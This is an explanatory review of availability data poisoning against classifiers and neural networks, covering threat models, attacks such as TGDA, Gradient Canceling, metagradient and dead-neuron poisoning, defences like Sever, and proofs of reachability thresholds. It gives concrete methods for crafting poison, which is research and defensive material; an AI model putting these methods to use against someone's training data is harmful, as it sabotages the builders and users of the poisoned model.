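# Data poisoning that makes a neural network useless: what has and has not been demonstrated

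## What an availability attack is and how attackers are compared

Data poisoning means changing or adding training data to harm the model trained on it. It is a threat because most people who build models scrape their data from the web or collect it from users, and some of the people who supply that data may be hostile. In an availability attack, also called an indiscriminate attack, the attacker wants the model to fail on ordinary inputs in general, so that nobody can use it.

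The idea predates the current interest in neural networks. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces it to attacks on a system that generated signatures for detecting worms, in 2006, and on spam filters, in 2008. For the spam filter attack, researchers wrote spam full of words that are common in legitimate mail. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and threw away more legitimate messages, giving users a reason to turn it off.

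Neural networks have proved much harder to break this way. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) observe in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that existing attacks work best on convex models, whose training loss forms a single valley. Some of these attacks rely on that shape, and others take too much computation on a deep network. The resistance may therefore come from neural networks themselves, or only from the limits of the attacks tried so far.

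### How one example moves the weights

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the labels of the training examples. The gradient of the loss is a list of the rates at which the loss rises as each weight increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss.

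Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would be slow. The learner instead draws a small random batch, averages the gradients of the examples in it, takes a step, and goes on to the next batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and training usually takes many. This procedure is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

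Here θ is the weights, η is the step size (the learning rate), and g_i is the gradient of example i in a batch of n.

Each example counts equally in that average, but a longer gradient moves the weights further. Suppose a batch holds 99 clean examples and one poisoned one. To stall the step, the poisoned gradient must point in exactly the opposite direction to the clean examples' average gradient and be 99 times as long. If it is longer still, the step raises the loss on the clean examples and makes the model worse. It is hard for a real image with a real label to produce such a gradient, although the required length tends to fall as the model fits its data and the clean average shrinks.

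The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, also matters. Kingma and Ba (2014) proposed an alternative to plain SGD in *Adam*. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still counts it among the most commonly used optimisers. In the version described in *Why Adam Can Beat SGD* (2026), the learner keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square, then moves the weight by the first divided by the square root of the second.

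If a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time and one batch produces a gradient of 100, SGD moves that weight 100 times as far as usual. Adam at its common settings (its running averages keep 0.9 and 0.999 of their previous values) moves it only about 3.3 times as far, because the spike also increases the number Adam divides by. The spike also enlarges the next few steps, and the larger divisor then keeps ordinary steps short for a thousand steps or more. A very large gradient is therefore less effective against Adam than against SGD, and an attack that works on one may fail on the other.

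### Availability attacks, targeted attacks and backdoors

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates three kinds of poisoning with a classifier that tells dogs from parrots. In an availability attack, the attacker swaps the labels on some of the training pictures. This tilts the boundary between the two classes, so the classifier makes more errors on future pictures of both animals. In a targeted attack, the classifier still labels almost every picture correctly, but the poison makes it label one particular dog as a parrot. In a backdoor attack, the attacker puts a yellow sticker on a few training pictures and labels them all "parrot". The trained classifier then labels any picture with the sticker as a parrot.

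Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that a backdoor attacker has to alter the training data and later add the trigger to an input.

Targeted attacks and backdoors leave overall accuracy largely intact, which helps to hide them. Their success with small amounts of poison is therefore poor evidence about availability attacks. When a yellow sticker triggers a backdoor, nothing in the clean data contradicts the new rule, because no clean image contains the sticker. But an attacker who wants the model to fail on ordinary dogs has to counteract thousands of clean examples in every epoch.

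Security researchers also use the word "availability" for attacks that make a model run slowly or use more power. Those attacks are different because the model's answers may stay correct.

### What "useless" should mean

Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, describe an availability attack as one that leaves the model "plainly unusable", and for a complete one they set the bar at chance level. That is the accuracy of guessing: 10% when there are ten equally common classes, 50% when there are two. (With unequal classes the bar has to move. If nine pictures in ten show dogs, a model that answers "dog" every time scores 90% and has learned nothing.)

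A model should count as useless only when its accuracy falls close to that of guessing. This bar is strict because a model can lose a lot of accuracy and still be useful. If a ten-class model drops from 95% to 80%, its errors quadruple, which may be reason enough to withdraw it from a medical product or a car. But it keeps 70 of its original 85-point advantage over guessing, so its answers still carry most of the information they did before, and it would be good enough for some jobs. At 10%, its answers carry essentially no information and are no better than guesses. A paper that reports the first kind of damage has shown that poisoning reduces accuracy, but not that it can make a model useless. Both kinds are called "availability attacks", so readers can easily miss the difference.

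An attack's measured effect also depends on when in training researchers test the model's accuracy. Learners commonly check a model on held-out data during training and save the best weights. If accuracy climbs to 65% in the fourth epoch and then collapses, the final model is useless, but the learner can still use the weights saved at 65%.

An attack that meets this standard is hard to hide. NIST notes that availability poisoning usually shows up in ordinary performance metrics. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), rules it out when the victim has hired the attacker to train the model, because a model with poor accuracy would fail the victim's check on delivery. The victim of a successful attack loses the training run and the resources needed to find the poison and start again.

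### What the attacker knows, may do, and when

Poisoning attacks make such different assumptions about the attacker that a result means little unless the reader knows what was assumed. These assumptions are called the threat model, and they cover what the attacker knows, what the attacker is allowed to do, and when the attacker acts.

**Knowledge.** The least informed attacker knows nothing about the victim's system. The next knows the architecture (the network's layout) and has an auxiliary dataset, meaning data from the same distribution as the victim's. That attacker can train a surrogate model, build poison against it, and hope that the poison also works on the victim's model. A better-informed attacker has the training set itself and the full training recipe. The next level is knowing the current weights, and the highest is knowing the exact batch that the learner is about to use.

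The usual labels don't capture these distinctions. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including training data and architecture, but an attacker who knows all that before training starts still does not have the weights at step 5,000. Those weights depend on the random starting point and the order of the batches, so the attacker can only simulate them.

Attackers differ in what they can do to the training data. The mildest assumption is that they can add examples, which anyone can do to a dataset scraped from the public web. Altering existing examples is a stronger assumption. Lu and colleagues consider it less realistic because the attacker must have broken into the victim's database. It does suit people who want to spoil their own data for unauthorised training, which is the purpose of so-called unlearnable examples. Some attackers can change only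 the labels, and others only the inputs, as when they submit files to a malware database and antivirus software assigns the labels. An attacker inside the training pipeline might change only the order in which examples arrive.

Most studies also limit what a poisoned example may look like. The allowed inputs and labels form the feasible set. For images, this set may contain every picture with valid pixel values and a valid label, or only pictures close to real ones.

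An attacker who can send gradients has more freedom than one who can only supply training data. In federated learning, many participants train one model together by computing updates on their own devices and sending them to a server. A dishonest participant can send any list of numbers, even one that no image would produce as a gradient. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, while a gradient has one for every weight in the network, often millions.

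Attackers differ in how often they can act. In one-time poisoning, the attacker prepares all the poison before training begins. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) explains that this is difficult because the attacker has to anticipate what the model will become after training on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Per-step poisoning removes most of that difficulty, because the attacker can look at the current weights, make poison for exactly those weights, see the result, and repeat. Systems that occasionally retrain on new user data fall between the two, since a patient attacker gets several attempts but not thousands.

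### Counting the poison

Papers count poison in two ways. The poisoning ratio, ε, is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones; Lu and colleagues use it in both their papers. The contamination level, α, is the poisoned share of everything the learner receives, and Bouaziz and colleagues use that. The conversion is

$$\alpha = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

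| Poisoning ratio ε | Contamination level α | Poisoned examples added to 50,000 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 500 |
| 3% | 2.9% | 1,500 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 5,000 |
| 100% | 50% | 50,000 |
| 400% | 80% | 200,000 |

The ratio of poisoned to clean data is close to α, the poisoned fraction of the whole training set, when there is little poison. When there is a lot, the ratio can mislead badly, because "100% poison" sounds like a wholly corrupted dataset but means that half the data are clean. An attacker can bring α to 100% only by altering or replacing the whole training set, not by adding examples.

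Even after conversion, a percentage means little unless we know when the attacker supplies the poisoned images. If a learner trains for 50 epochs on 39,600 clean images, and each batch contains 99 of them plus one poisoned image, training takes 400 steps per epoch and 20,000 in all. A one-time attacker supplies 400 poisoned images, and the learner sees each of them 50 times. A per-step attacker supplies 20,000 different images, about half as many as the whole clean dataset, each made for the model's weights at that step. In both cases α is 1% and the learner processes a poisoned image 20,000 times.

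The two attackers' poison is also spread differently across batches. If 1% of the training set is one-time poison and the learner draws shuffled batches of 100, more than a third of the batches will contain no poison, while the per-step attacker has a poisoned image in every batch. Bouaziz and colleagues report chance-level accuracy from 1% poison, but their 1% is a share of each batch that the attacker renews at every step. Their result therefore can't be compared with a one-time result at ε = 1% as though the two attackers had the same budget.

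### A map of the attackers

Bouaziz and colleagues map attackers on two axes, with the most constrained nearest the origin. The first axis is how much the attacker knows, from the model's architecture to its weights and beyond. The second is how freely the attacker can interact with the model. From least to most freedom, an attacker can poison once with valid data, supply fresh valid data at every step, supply fresh data of any form at every step, supply arbitrary gradients at every step, or do anything.

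Traditional data poisoning is near the origin, where the map shows no known availability attack. The attackers studied in robust distributed learning, which concerns shared training with dishonest participants, are far from the origin. They send false gradients and have long been able to make a model useless. The question is how close to the origin an attacker can be and still do this.

Comparing the two ends of the map will not settle that, because the freedom axis combines what an attacker may send with how often. If a gradient attacker succeeds where a traditional poisoner fails, either difference could be the reason. Bouaziz and colleagues call this a confounding factor and remove it by letting both kinds of attacker act at every step. They describe the resulting threat model as impractical for now. The map also has no axis for the amount of poison, so an attacker who adds 1% and one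 who corrupts the entire dataset would occupy the same spot.

The weakest attacker still deserves the closest look, because they only have to put a limited number of bad examples where a data collector will find them, and they have no further part in the training.

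## Experiments that add poisoned examples once, before training

### Spam filters and support vector machines

One-time poisoning worked early against simple learners. The 2008 spam filter attack, by Nelson and colleagues, exploited the fact that such a filter scores words by how often they appear in spam. Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and the word "invoice" appears in 100 of the legitimate ones and 10 of the spam. Based on those rates alone, a message with that word is about 9% likely to be spam. If an attacker then sends 100 more spam messages containing the word, a poisoning ratio of 1%, the figure rises to 52%. For a rarer word, found in 20 legitimate messages and 2 spam messages, it rises from 9% to 83%. Each poisoned message can hold a whole dictionary, so the same 100 messages can raise the scores of thousands of words at once.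 Because ordinary messages are much shorter, 1% of the mail can supply most of the spam counts for nearly every word.

In 2012, Biggio and colleagues attacked a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Only the examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it determine its position, so a single well-placed point can shift it. The attackers found such points by gradient ascent, moving a poisoned example in small steps that raised the model's error.

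Their experiments used only 100 training images of handwritten digits, with up to 9% poison. In 2022 Lu and colleagues reran the attack on images of the digits 1 and 7, keeping the poison at 3% while making the training set larger. The attack grew weaker as the set grew, even though the number of poisoned images grew too. Early successes on small samples are therefore weak evidence of how well such attacks work on full datasets.

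Simple learners also don't collapse when some of their training labels are randomly wrong. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, gave random wrong labels to 5%, 10% and 20% of 8,000 training images from two datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They tested two linear models and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The largest loss was about 7 points, for a linear model with 20% of its labels wrong. The random forest always lost less than one point. Serious damage takes poison designed for the learner, and designing it is a hard computational problem.

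### The two-level problem

An attacker who adds data once has to solve one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is the victim's: find the weights that best fit the clean and poisoned data together. The outer problem is the attacker's: choose the poison so that those weights do as badly as possible on new data. The attacker rarely has the victim's test set, so a held-out validation set stands in for it:

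$$\max_{D_p}\; L(D_{val};\, w^*) \quad \text{where} \quad w^* = \arg\min_{w}\; L(D_{tr} \cup D_p;\, w)$$

Here L is the loss, D_tr the clean training data, D_p the poison and D_val the validation data.

To improve a poisoned image by gradient ascent, the attacker has to know how the trained weights would change if a pixel changed. A simple model allows an exact answer. At the bottom of its single valley, the gradient of the training loss is zero. Changing a pixel makes the gradient slightly different from zero, and the weights must then move until it is zero again:

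$$\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x} = -H^{-1}\, \nabla_x \nabla_w L$$

In this formula, x is the poisoned image and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Logistic regression, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixels, has 7,850 weights when trained on MNIST, the standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. For this model, H has about 62 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle.

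ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, has about 11 million weights, so its H would have over 100 trillion entries. Another difficulty is that a deep network's loss has many low points, and which one training approaches depends partly on chance. The formula also assumes that the gradient is exactly zero, but training tends to stop before that point.

Muñoz-González and colleagues tried to get around this in 2017 with back-gradient optimisation. According to Lu and colleagues, the attacker follows only a limited number of training steps instead of working out where complete training would end up, treats those steps as one long formula, and works backwards through it to calculate how each poisoned pixel affected the result. The method can attack neural networks and seemed effective on 1,000 training images. However, Zhao and Lao (2020) point out in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning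 Attacks Against Neural Networks* that Muñoz-González and colleagues described deep networks as a challenge and their own effect on them as small.

On the full MNIST set, the attack did little damage, and it was very slow because it makes poisoned images one at a time. With 3% poison, Lu and colleagues needed 27 hours to lower logistic regression's accuracy by 2.5 points. Against a small convolutional network (the usual design for images), the attack ran for 2,153 hours, about three months, and lowered accuracy by 0.09 points.

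One shortcut is to give both sides the same loss, so that the victim minimises the training loss on the mixture and the attacker tries to raise it. This is much easier to compute, but it can favour poison that no model could fit, which raises the training loss without necessarily changing any answer on clean images. When Lu and colleagues tried it on the convolutional network, accuracy rose by 0.4 points.

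### Poisoning as a game: TGDA

In 2022, Lu and colleagues proposed an attack called Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA), which keeps the two losses separate. They treat poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best reply. The attacker leads by choosing the poison, and the victim follows by training on it.

In practice, the attacker simulates a victim taking 20 ordinary training steps on the mixture. The attacker then takes one step that raises the validation loss, and the cycle repeats. The attacker's step uses the formula with H in it, but without computing H in full. Instead, the attacker solves for the one product the formula needs with conjugate gradient, an iterative method in which each step takes time proportional to the number of weights.

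Second, Lu and colleagues trained a network to make the poisoned images, whereas earlier attackers adjusted each image separately. The network takes real images with their labels and returns thousands of altered images in one pass, leaving the labels unchanged. Finally, they threw away the simulated victim, trained a new model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data, and measured its accuracy on clean test images.

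At ε = 3%, TGDA lowered accuracy on MNIST by 2.8 percentage points for logistic regression, 1.5 for a small fully connected network and 1.1 for the convolutional network. The attack on the convolutional network took 75 hours instead of three months. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, TGDA lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.5 points from a clean accuracy of 95%. That attack took 162 hours on eight graphics processors.

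These drops are small, but much larger than those from earlier attacks on the same networks. Nearly all of the attack's strength came from anticipating how the victim would respond to the poison, which helps explain the improvement. In a control experiment where the simulated victim took no training steps between the attacker's moves, the drop for the fully connected network shrank from 1.5 points to 0.02.

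That need for foresight is also a weakness, because the attacker has to know what to simulate. Poison that Lu and colleagues made for logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.3 points. But poison made for the convolutional network lowered the fully connected network's accuracy by 1.5 points, as much as poison made specifically for the fully connected network.

### Gradient Canceling

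In 2023, Lu and colleagues returned to the question of how much of the weakness came from the attack and how much from neural networks. For comparison, they used no poison and instead changed a trained model's weights directly, which no real poisoner could do. They used a method by Sun and colleagues to move the weights in the direction that raised the loss.

TGDA's poison moved the MNIST convolutional network's weights by 74% of their original length, but accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. Overwriting the weights directly by 50% lowered accuracy by about 25 points, and overwriting them by 100% left the network at 13% accuracy, close to guessing. Very bad weights therefore exist at about the distance that poison can already move a network, but TGDA did not move the network toward them.

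Gradient Canceling searches for poisoned examples that lead training to weights the attacker has already picked, instead of searching directly for harmful examples.

1. Train a model on clean data, then overwrite its weights to make it bad. These are the target parameters, and they stay fixed from here on.
2. Compute the average gradient of the clean data at those weights. At good weights it would be near zero. At bad weights it is long, because the clean data would pull the model back towards better answers.
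3. Copy a random sample of clean images, with their labels, to serve as the starting poison.
4. Change the pixels of these images, over 1,000 rounds, so that their gradient cancels the clean one as nearly as possible.
5. Add the finished images to the clean data and train a new model from scratch.

Step 4 minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\| g_{clean} + \varepsilon\, g_{poison} \big\|^2$$

where each g is an average gradient at the target weights. If the sum reaches zero, gradient descent has no reason to leave those weights. The factor ε means that scarce poison again needs long gradients: at ε = 3%, the poison's average must be about 33 times as long as the clean one.

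Step 1 saves computation because the target weights stay fixed, so the attacker doesn't have to retrain a model after each change to the poison. This turns the two-level problem into a single-level one. Cancelling the gradient means that training would stay at the target weights if it reached them, but it doesn't guarantee that a new model will reach them. With logistic regression, the loss has only one minimum whatever the data, so training ends at the target. A neural network has many points where the gradient is zero, and training may end at another of them.

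The results were still much better than TGDA's. The figures below are the percentage points that each model lost.

| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Weights overwritten directly | Gradient Canceling, ε = 3% / 10% / 100% | TGDA, ε = 3% / 10% / 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.4% | 70.9 | 23.0 / 63.8 / 67.0 | 2.8 / 4.0 / 9.0 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.1% | 24.8 | 9.6 / 20.1 / 23.8 | 1.1 / 1.3 / 4.8 |
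| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 21.7 | 13.7 / 16.4 / 18.3 | 5.5 / 6.3 / 17.2 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.7% | 24.8 | 13.2 / 16.1 / 20.2 | 4.4 / 6.5 / 14.3 |

With 10% poison, logistic regression falls to 28.5% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The neural networks do far better. ResNet-18 still reaches 81% accuracy at ε = 3% and 77% at ε = 100%, when half of its training data is poison. ResNet-34 still reaches 46.5% at ε = 100% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, so guessing would score 0.5%.

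On ResNet-18, multiplying the poison budget by more than 30 adds surprisingly little damage, under 5 points. At the larger budget, TGDA does almost as much damage as Gradient Canceling, so Gradient Canceling's advantage here is mainly that it does more damage with a small budget.

### Why the drops level off

The column for overwritten weights explains most of the levelling off. The target weights that Lu and colleagues chose for ResNet-18 would score 73% if someone installed them directly, so poison that reproduced them perfectly would leave a model with that same accuracy. Lu and colleagues came close to this target, but they never tried to make the model useless, so the 18-point drop doesn't measure the most that poison could do.

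More harmful target weights tend to require more poison. Lu and colleagues derive a reachability threshold for each target, a poisoning ratio below which no added data can make those weights a resting point of training. They prepared a range of targets, discarded those whose thresholds were out of reach, ran the attack on the rest, and kept the most harmful one it could roughly reproduce. Even the mild ResNet-18 target had an estimated threshold of 129%. The ceiling on the damage was thus partly their choice, made because the poison budget was limited.

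The choice matters even between targets that give the same answers. Halving all the weights in a linear model only makes it less confident, since the highest-scoring class stays the same. Yet halving the weights of the logistic regression target cut its threshold from 115% to 54%, because the clean data pull less strongly against a model that is less confident in its wrong answers. With the halved target, 3% poison lowered accuracy by 44 points, nearly double the earlier figure. At ε = 100%, accuracy fell by 79.6 points to 12.8%.

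That is close to chance and worse than the target's accuracy (about 21%), so the new model must differ from the target. A target's accuracy is therefore a good guide to the damage, but not a strict limit on it. The same technique had much less effect on the neural networks. The convolutional network's accuracy loss rose from 9.6 to 12.0 points at ε = 3%, and from 23.8 to 24.6 at ε = 100%.

### Valid pixels and the Sever filter

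All the MNIST results so far have a major limitation, which is that the attack could use pixel values outside the range of real images. An image file can't store a pixel brighter than white, so an attacker who has to submit ordinary image files must keep the poison within that range. Lu and colleagues tested this case by clipping the poison to the range of the clean data.

They also tested Sever, a filter by Diakonikolas and colleagues. Sever computes the gradient of every training example and finds the direction in which these gradients vary most. It gives a high outlier score to examples that lie far out along that direction, and it removes the ones with the highest scores. This suits the problem well, since a small amount of poison can only win with unusually long gradients. The table again gives points lost on MNIST. (The 3% figure for logistic regression differs slightly from the one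 above, as it does in the original.)

| Model | ε | No restriction | Clipped pixels | Sever | Clipped pixels and Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3% | 22.8 | 11.3 | 12.8 | 9.7 |
| Logistic regression | 10% | 63.8 | 26.8 | 59.8 | 25.5 |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 67.0 | 29.0 | 65.0 | 27.9 |
| Convolutional network | 3% | 9.6 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Convolutional network | 10% | 20.1 | 12.5 | 16.6 | 11.3 |
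| Convolutional network | 100% | 23.8 | 13.3 | 21.1 | 12.5 |

In most rows, clipping reduces the damage more than the filter does. It removes over half of the damage to logistic regression at ε = 10%, and the model that had fallen to 28.5% now stays at about 66%. The 28.5% result, the most dramatic in this line of work, therefore depends on inputs that an image dataset would not contain.

Sever helps most when there is little poison. It removes 44% of the damage to logistic regression at ε = 3%, but only 6% at ε = 10%. With more poison, each example can contribute its share of the damage with a shorter gradient, so it looks less unusual. Clipped poison is weaker but also looks less unusual, so Sever has less effect on it too.

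Defences can also reduce accuracy more than a mild attack does. Lu and colleagues tried Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits the data into many parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote, so that a poisoned example can affect only one vote. With 0.8% poison, the unprotected convolutional network lost 2.8 points of accuracy. Splitting the data into 3,000 parts nearly halved the loss from poison, but the split itself lowered clean accuracy from 99% to 93%.

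The restriction to realistic images matters even more when the victim trains only part of a network. Many developers download a pre-trained network, freeze it, and train one new layer on top for their own task. The frozen part turns each image into a list of features, and the new layer is a linear model. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applied Gradient Canceling to this arrangement on CIFAR-10, assuming the frozen part was trustworthy.

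At ε = 3% and with no limits on the poisoned images, accuracy fell from 93% to 54% for a network that had learned its features from ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, and from 90% to 60% for one that had learned them from CIFAR-10 itself. But the poisoned images were obviously not real photographs, and some had values 100 times those of the clean images. When the poisoned images had to have valid pixels and somewhat resemble real photographs, the drops in accuracy shrank to 4.4 and 2.5 points, respectively.

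They recovered some of the attack's lost effectiveness by splitting it into stages. First they looked for harmful features, which was easy. Then they looked for images that resembled real ones but that the frozen network would turn into those features. For the ImageNet network, this lowered accuracy to 72% at ε = 3% under the stricter of two settings for resemblance, and to 60% under the looser one. About a tenth of the images in this attack still had abnormal pixel values, so a simple check would catch some of them. The target layer's own accuracy, 49%, was again the limit, and no version of the attack lowered accuracy meaningfully below it.

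### Following the whole training run

Gradient Canceling avoids the two-level problem. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) tackles it directly by working backwards through every training step to compute a "metagradient", the gradient of the finished model's loss with respect to the training data. Back-gradient optimisation had the same aim but did not fully achieve it.

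Storing every intermediate state of the model would take far too much memory, so the REPLAY algorithm stores a small number of checkpoints and re-runs parts of training from them to recover the other states as needed. The number of states in memory grows only logarithmically with the number of training steps. The re-runs must match the original run exactly, so the attacker has to fix every source of randomness, including the order of the data.

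With a standard training setup, exact metagradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful, because a tiny change in the data could greatly change the course of training. Engstrom and colleagues first had to make the setup smoother. Widening layers, shrinking the network's final outputs and moving its normalisation steps all helped, but slightly reduced accuracy. These changes also show how much this attacker controls or knows, since a real victim has no reason to train in a way that makes poisoning easy to plan.

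The attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92% to 78%. Engstrom and colleagues report that Gradient Canceling, the best earlier attack, reduced it only to 91% in their setting. Lu and colleagues had measured a much larger drop for Gradient Canceling, 13.7 points on ResNet-18 at ε = 3%. Differences in the networks, the training recipes or the permitted images could all contribute to the gap, and clipping is an obvious candidate because of its effect on MNIST. The larger drop is a weak basis for estimating what an attacker could do to an unfamiliar system, because it nearly vanished in another laboratory's setup.

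Engstrom and colleagues let the attacker replace a small fraction of the training images, whereas Lu and colleagues added new ones, but this probably explains little of the difference in their results. Lu and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST with a poisoning rate of 3%, and replacing images did at most a quarter of a point more damage than adding them.

A model with 78% accuracy is still far from useless. It keeps 68 points of its original 82-point advantage over guessing. But this experiment's better solution to the same problem lowered accuracy much more than earlier attacks did, so the earlier failures don't establish the limit of what an attacker who adds examples only once can do.

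### Trying to kill neurons

Another approach is to disrupt learning early in training instead of targeting the final weights. Most neural networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If a unit's input is negative for every training example, its output and the gradient through it are always zero, so the weights feeding it get no signal to change. The unit can then stay "dead" for the rest of training, and a network with enough dead units can't learn properly.

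*Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that exploits this weakness. The attacker first puts a private copy of the network into a bad state, either by training it on a short run of real examples in a harmful order or by rearranging the weights of neighbouring layers so that the negative ones are concentrated together. The attacker then records the gradient that real images of a given digit produce in that state, and uses gradient inversion, a technique for reconstructing an input from its gradient, to make synthetic images whose gradients point the same way.

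The attacker controls neither the victim's random starting weights nor how it shuffles its data. Li and colleagues added 200 synthetic images, all labelled as the same digit, to the 60,000 images of MNIST, a poisoning ratio of 0.33%. That is about a ninth of the smallest budget in the Gradient Canceling table. A small fully connected network reached 86–88% accuracy in most of the poisoned runs, compared with about 96% after five epochs of clean training.

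That is a striking drop for so little poison, but it should be treated with caution because each condition is a single run with one random seed, and more poison didn't consistently do more damage. When Li and colleagues added 2,000 images, 200 for each digit, the network finished close to clean accuracy under both versions of the attack. Some runs with a single digit also recovered. In one, accuracy stayed at 86–87% for four epochs and then jumped to about 94–95% in the fifth.

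The network may have stopped recognising one of the ten digits and later learned it again, which would explain both the size of the loss and the sudden recoveries. This is a guess based on the overall accuracy. If this is right, the attack delays the learning of one class and has little effect on the other nine. A run with 200 harmless extra images would also help, because adding any images changes the shuffled order, and one clean run isn't enough to tell how often this network gets stuck without an attacker.

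Training also lasted only five epochs, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is short, so the network might still have recovered from its deficit with more training. Longer runs with many seeds would settle most of these questions and would take little compute, since the network and dataset are both small.

The same researchers tested an attacker who only changes the order of the training data. Starting from the victim's initial weights, the attacker tries candidates from a pool of 5,000 real examples, picks the one that pushes the sum of a layer's weights lowest, and repeats. The victim trains on the chosen examples first, then on the rest as usual. With 100 chosen examples, accuracy after five epochs was 95.0% instead of 95.9%. The drop did not grow steadily with the number of chosen examples, since 20 lowered accuracy by 0.5 points and 50 lowered it by 0.3. Each setting was run only once,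 so differences of this size could be luck.

### Has any one-time attack reached chance level?

One published result appears to show that data poisoning can make a neural network useless. Zhao and Lao attacked ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18 that correctly identified 75% of test images across the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. After the attack, it put most images into a single class the attackers had chosen, and its accuracy fell to 6.7%, so low that hardly anyone would keep using it.

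But they got this result by continuing to train the finished model on only one poisoned image, with no clean examples to counteract its effect on the weights. When they mixed poison into clean images, using only 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, the drop was around 30 points.

A search for one-time attacks from 2025 and 2026 found none that reduces a neural network to chance accuracy when less than half of the training data is poison. Among the experiments that add data to a full training set, the lowest accuracy with a minority of poison is about 25%, for logistic regression at ε = 10%. That result used the halved target weights and pixel values that no image file could hold.

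## Proofs of what added data can and cannot reach

A proof can rule out attacks that nobody has tried, which a failed search for an attack cannot do. Researchers have proved that, for some models, a given amount of added data cannot produce a particular set of bad weights. They have also proved that some defences keep accuracy above a stated level whatever examples the attacker adds, up to a fixed number.

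### Reachable weights

In their 2023 paper, Lu and colleagues call target weights reachable if the gradients of the clean and poisoned data, each weighted by its share of the training set, sum to zero there:

$$(1-\alpha)\, g_{clean} + \alpha\, g_{poison} = 0$$

Here α is the contamination level and each g is an average gradient at the target weights w. Dividing by 1 − α gives g_clean + ε g_poison = 0. Gradient Canceling searches for poison that satisfies this equation by driving the left side toward zero. The target weights are reachable if any such poison exists.

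Whether added data can make the target a resting point of training depends on which gradients the permitted examples can produce. If no mixture of them has a long enough gradient in the right direction, no attack can do this, however much computing power the attacker has.

Least-squares regression, which predicts a number and penalises the squared error, has no such limit. Its gradient for an input x with correct value y is (w·x − y)x, which grows without bound as x or y grows. An attacker with half as many poisoned points can make up for it by moving them farther out, so any positive amount of poison is enough. When Lu and colleagues ran Gradient Canceling on a small regression problem, it reached the target at every poisoning ratio they tried, though the poisoned points lay farther from the clean data at the smaller ratios.

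### The threshold for logistic regression

Classifiers differ because their losses hardly penalise an answer that is confidently right. Take logistic regression with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and multiply each input by its label to get x. The model is right about an example when its margin, w·x, is positive, and a larger margin means more confidence. The loss is log(1 + e^(−w·x)), and its gradient is

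$$g = -\frac{x}{1+e^{\,w\cdot x}}$$

Lu and colleagues derive a threshold by taking the dot product of the cancellation condition with w. This replaces a condition on every weight with a condition on one number:

$$w\cdot g_{clean} = \varepsilon\,\big(-w\cdot g_{poison}\big)$$

If the left side is positive, training on the clean data would shrink the weights along the target's direction, so the poison has to push them outward equally hard. A poisoned example with margin t pushes outward by t/(1 + e^t). Moving the example farther out increases t, but it also raises the probability the model assigns to the example's label, which shrinks the factor 1/(1 + e^t). The push therefore reaches a maximum of 0.278 at t ≈ 1.28.

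No poisoned example can push harder than that, so no average of poisoned examples can either. The poisoning ratio must therefore be at least

$$\tau = \max\left(\frac{w\cdot g_{clean}}{0.278},\; 0\right)$$

When inputs can take any value, a ratio at or above a positive τ is also sufficient, because the attacker can put every poisoned example at a single point along the direction of the clean gradient. If w·g_clean is negative, τ is zero and any positive amount of poison is enough. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, gives the same kind of threshold with 1 in place of 0.278.

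### A one-dimensional example

This example applies these formulas to an invented dataset, so its numbers do not come from Lu and colleagues. Suppose that each input is a single number and that every clean input equals −1 when multiplied by its label. A good model then has a negative weight. The attacker's target is a weight of 0.01, which narrowly misclassifies every clean point, giving the wrong class a probability of 50.2%.

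The clean gradient at this weight is 1/(1 + e^(−0.01)), or 0.5025. Multiplying by the weight and dividing by 0.278 gives a threshold of about 1.8%. To succeed with so little poison, the attacker has to place it at an input of about 128, where the margin is 1.28.

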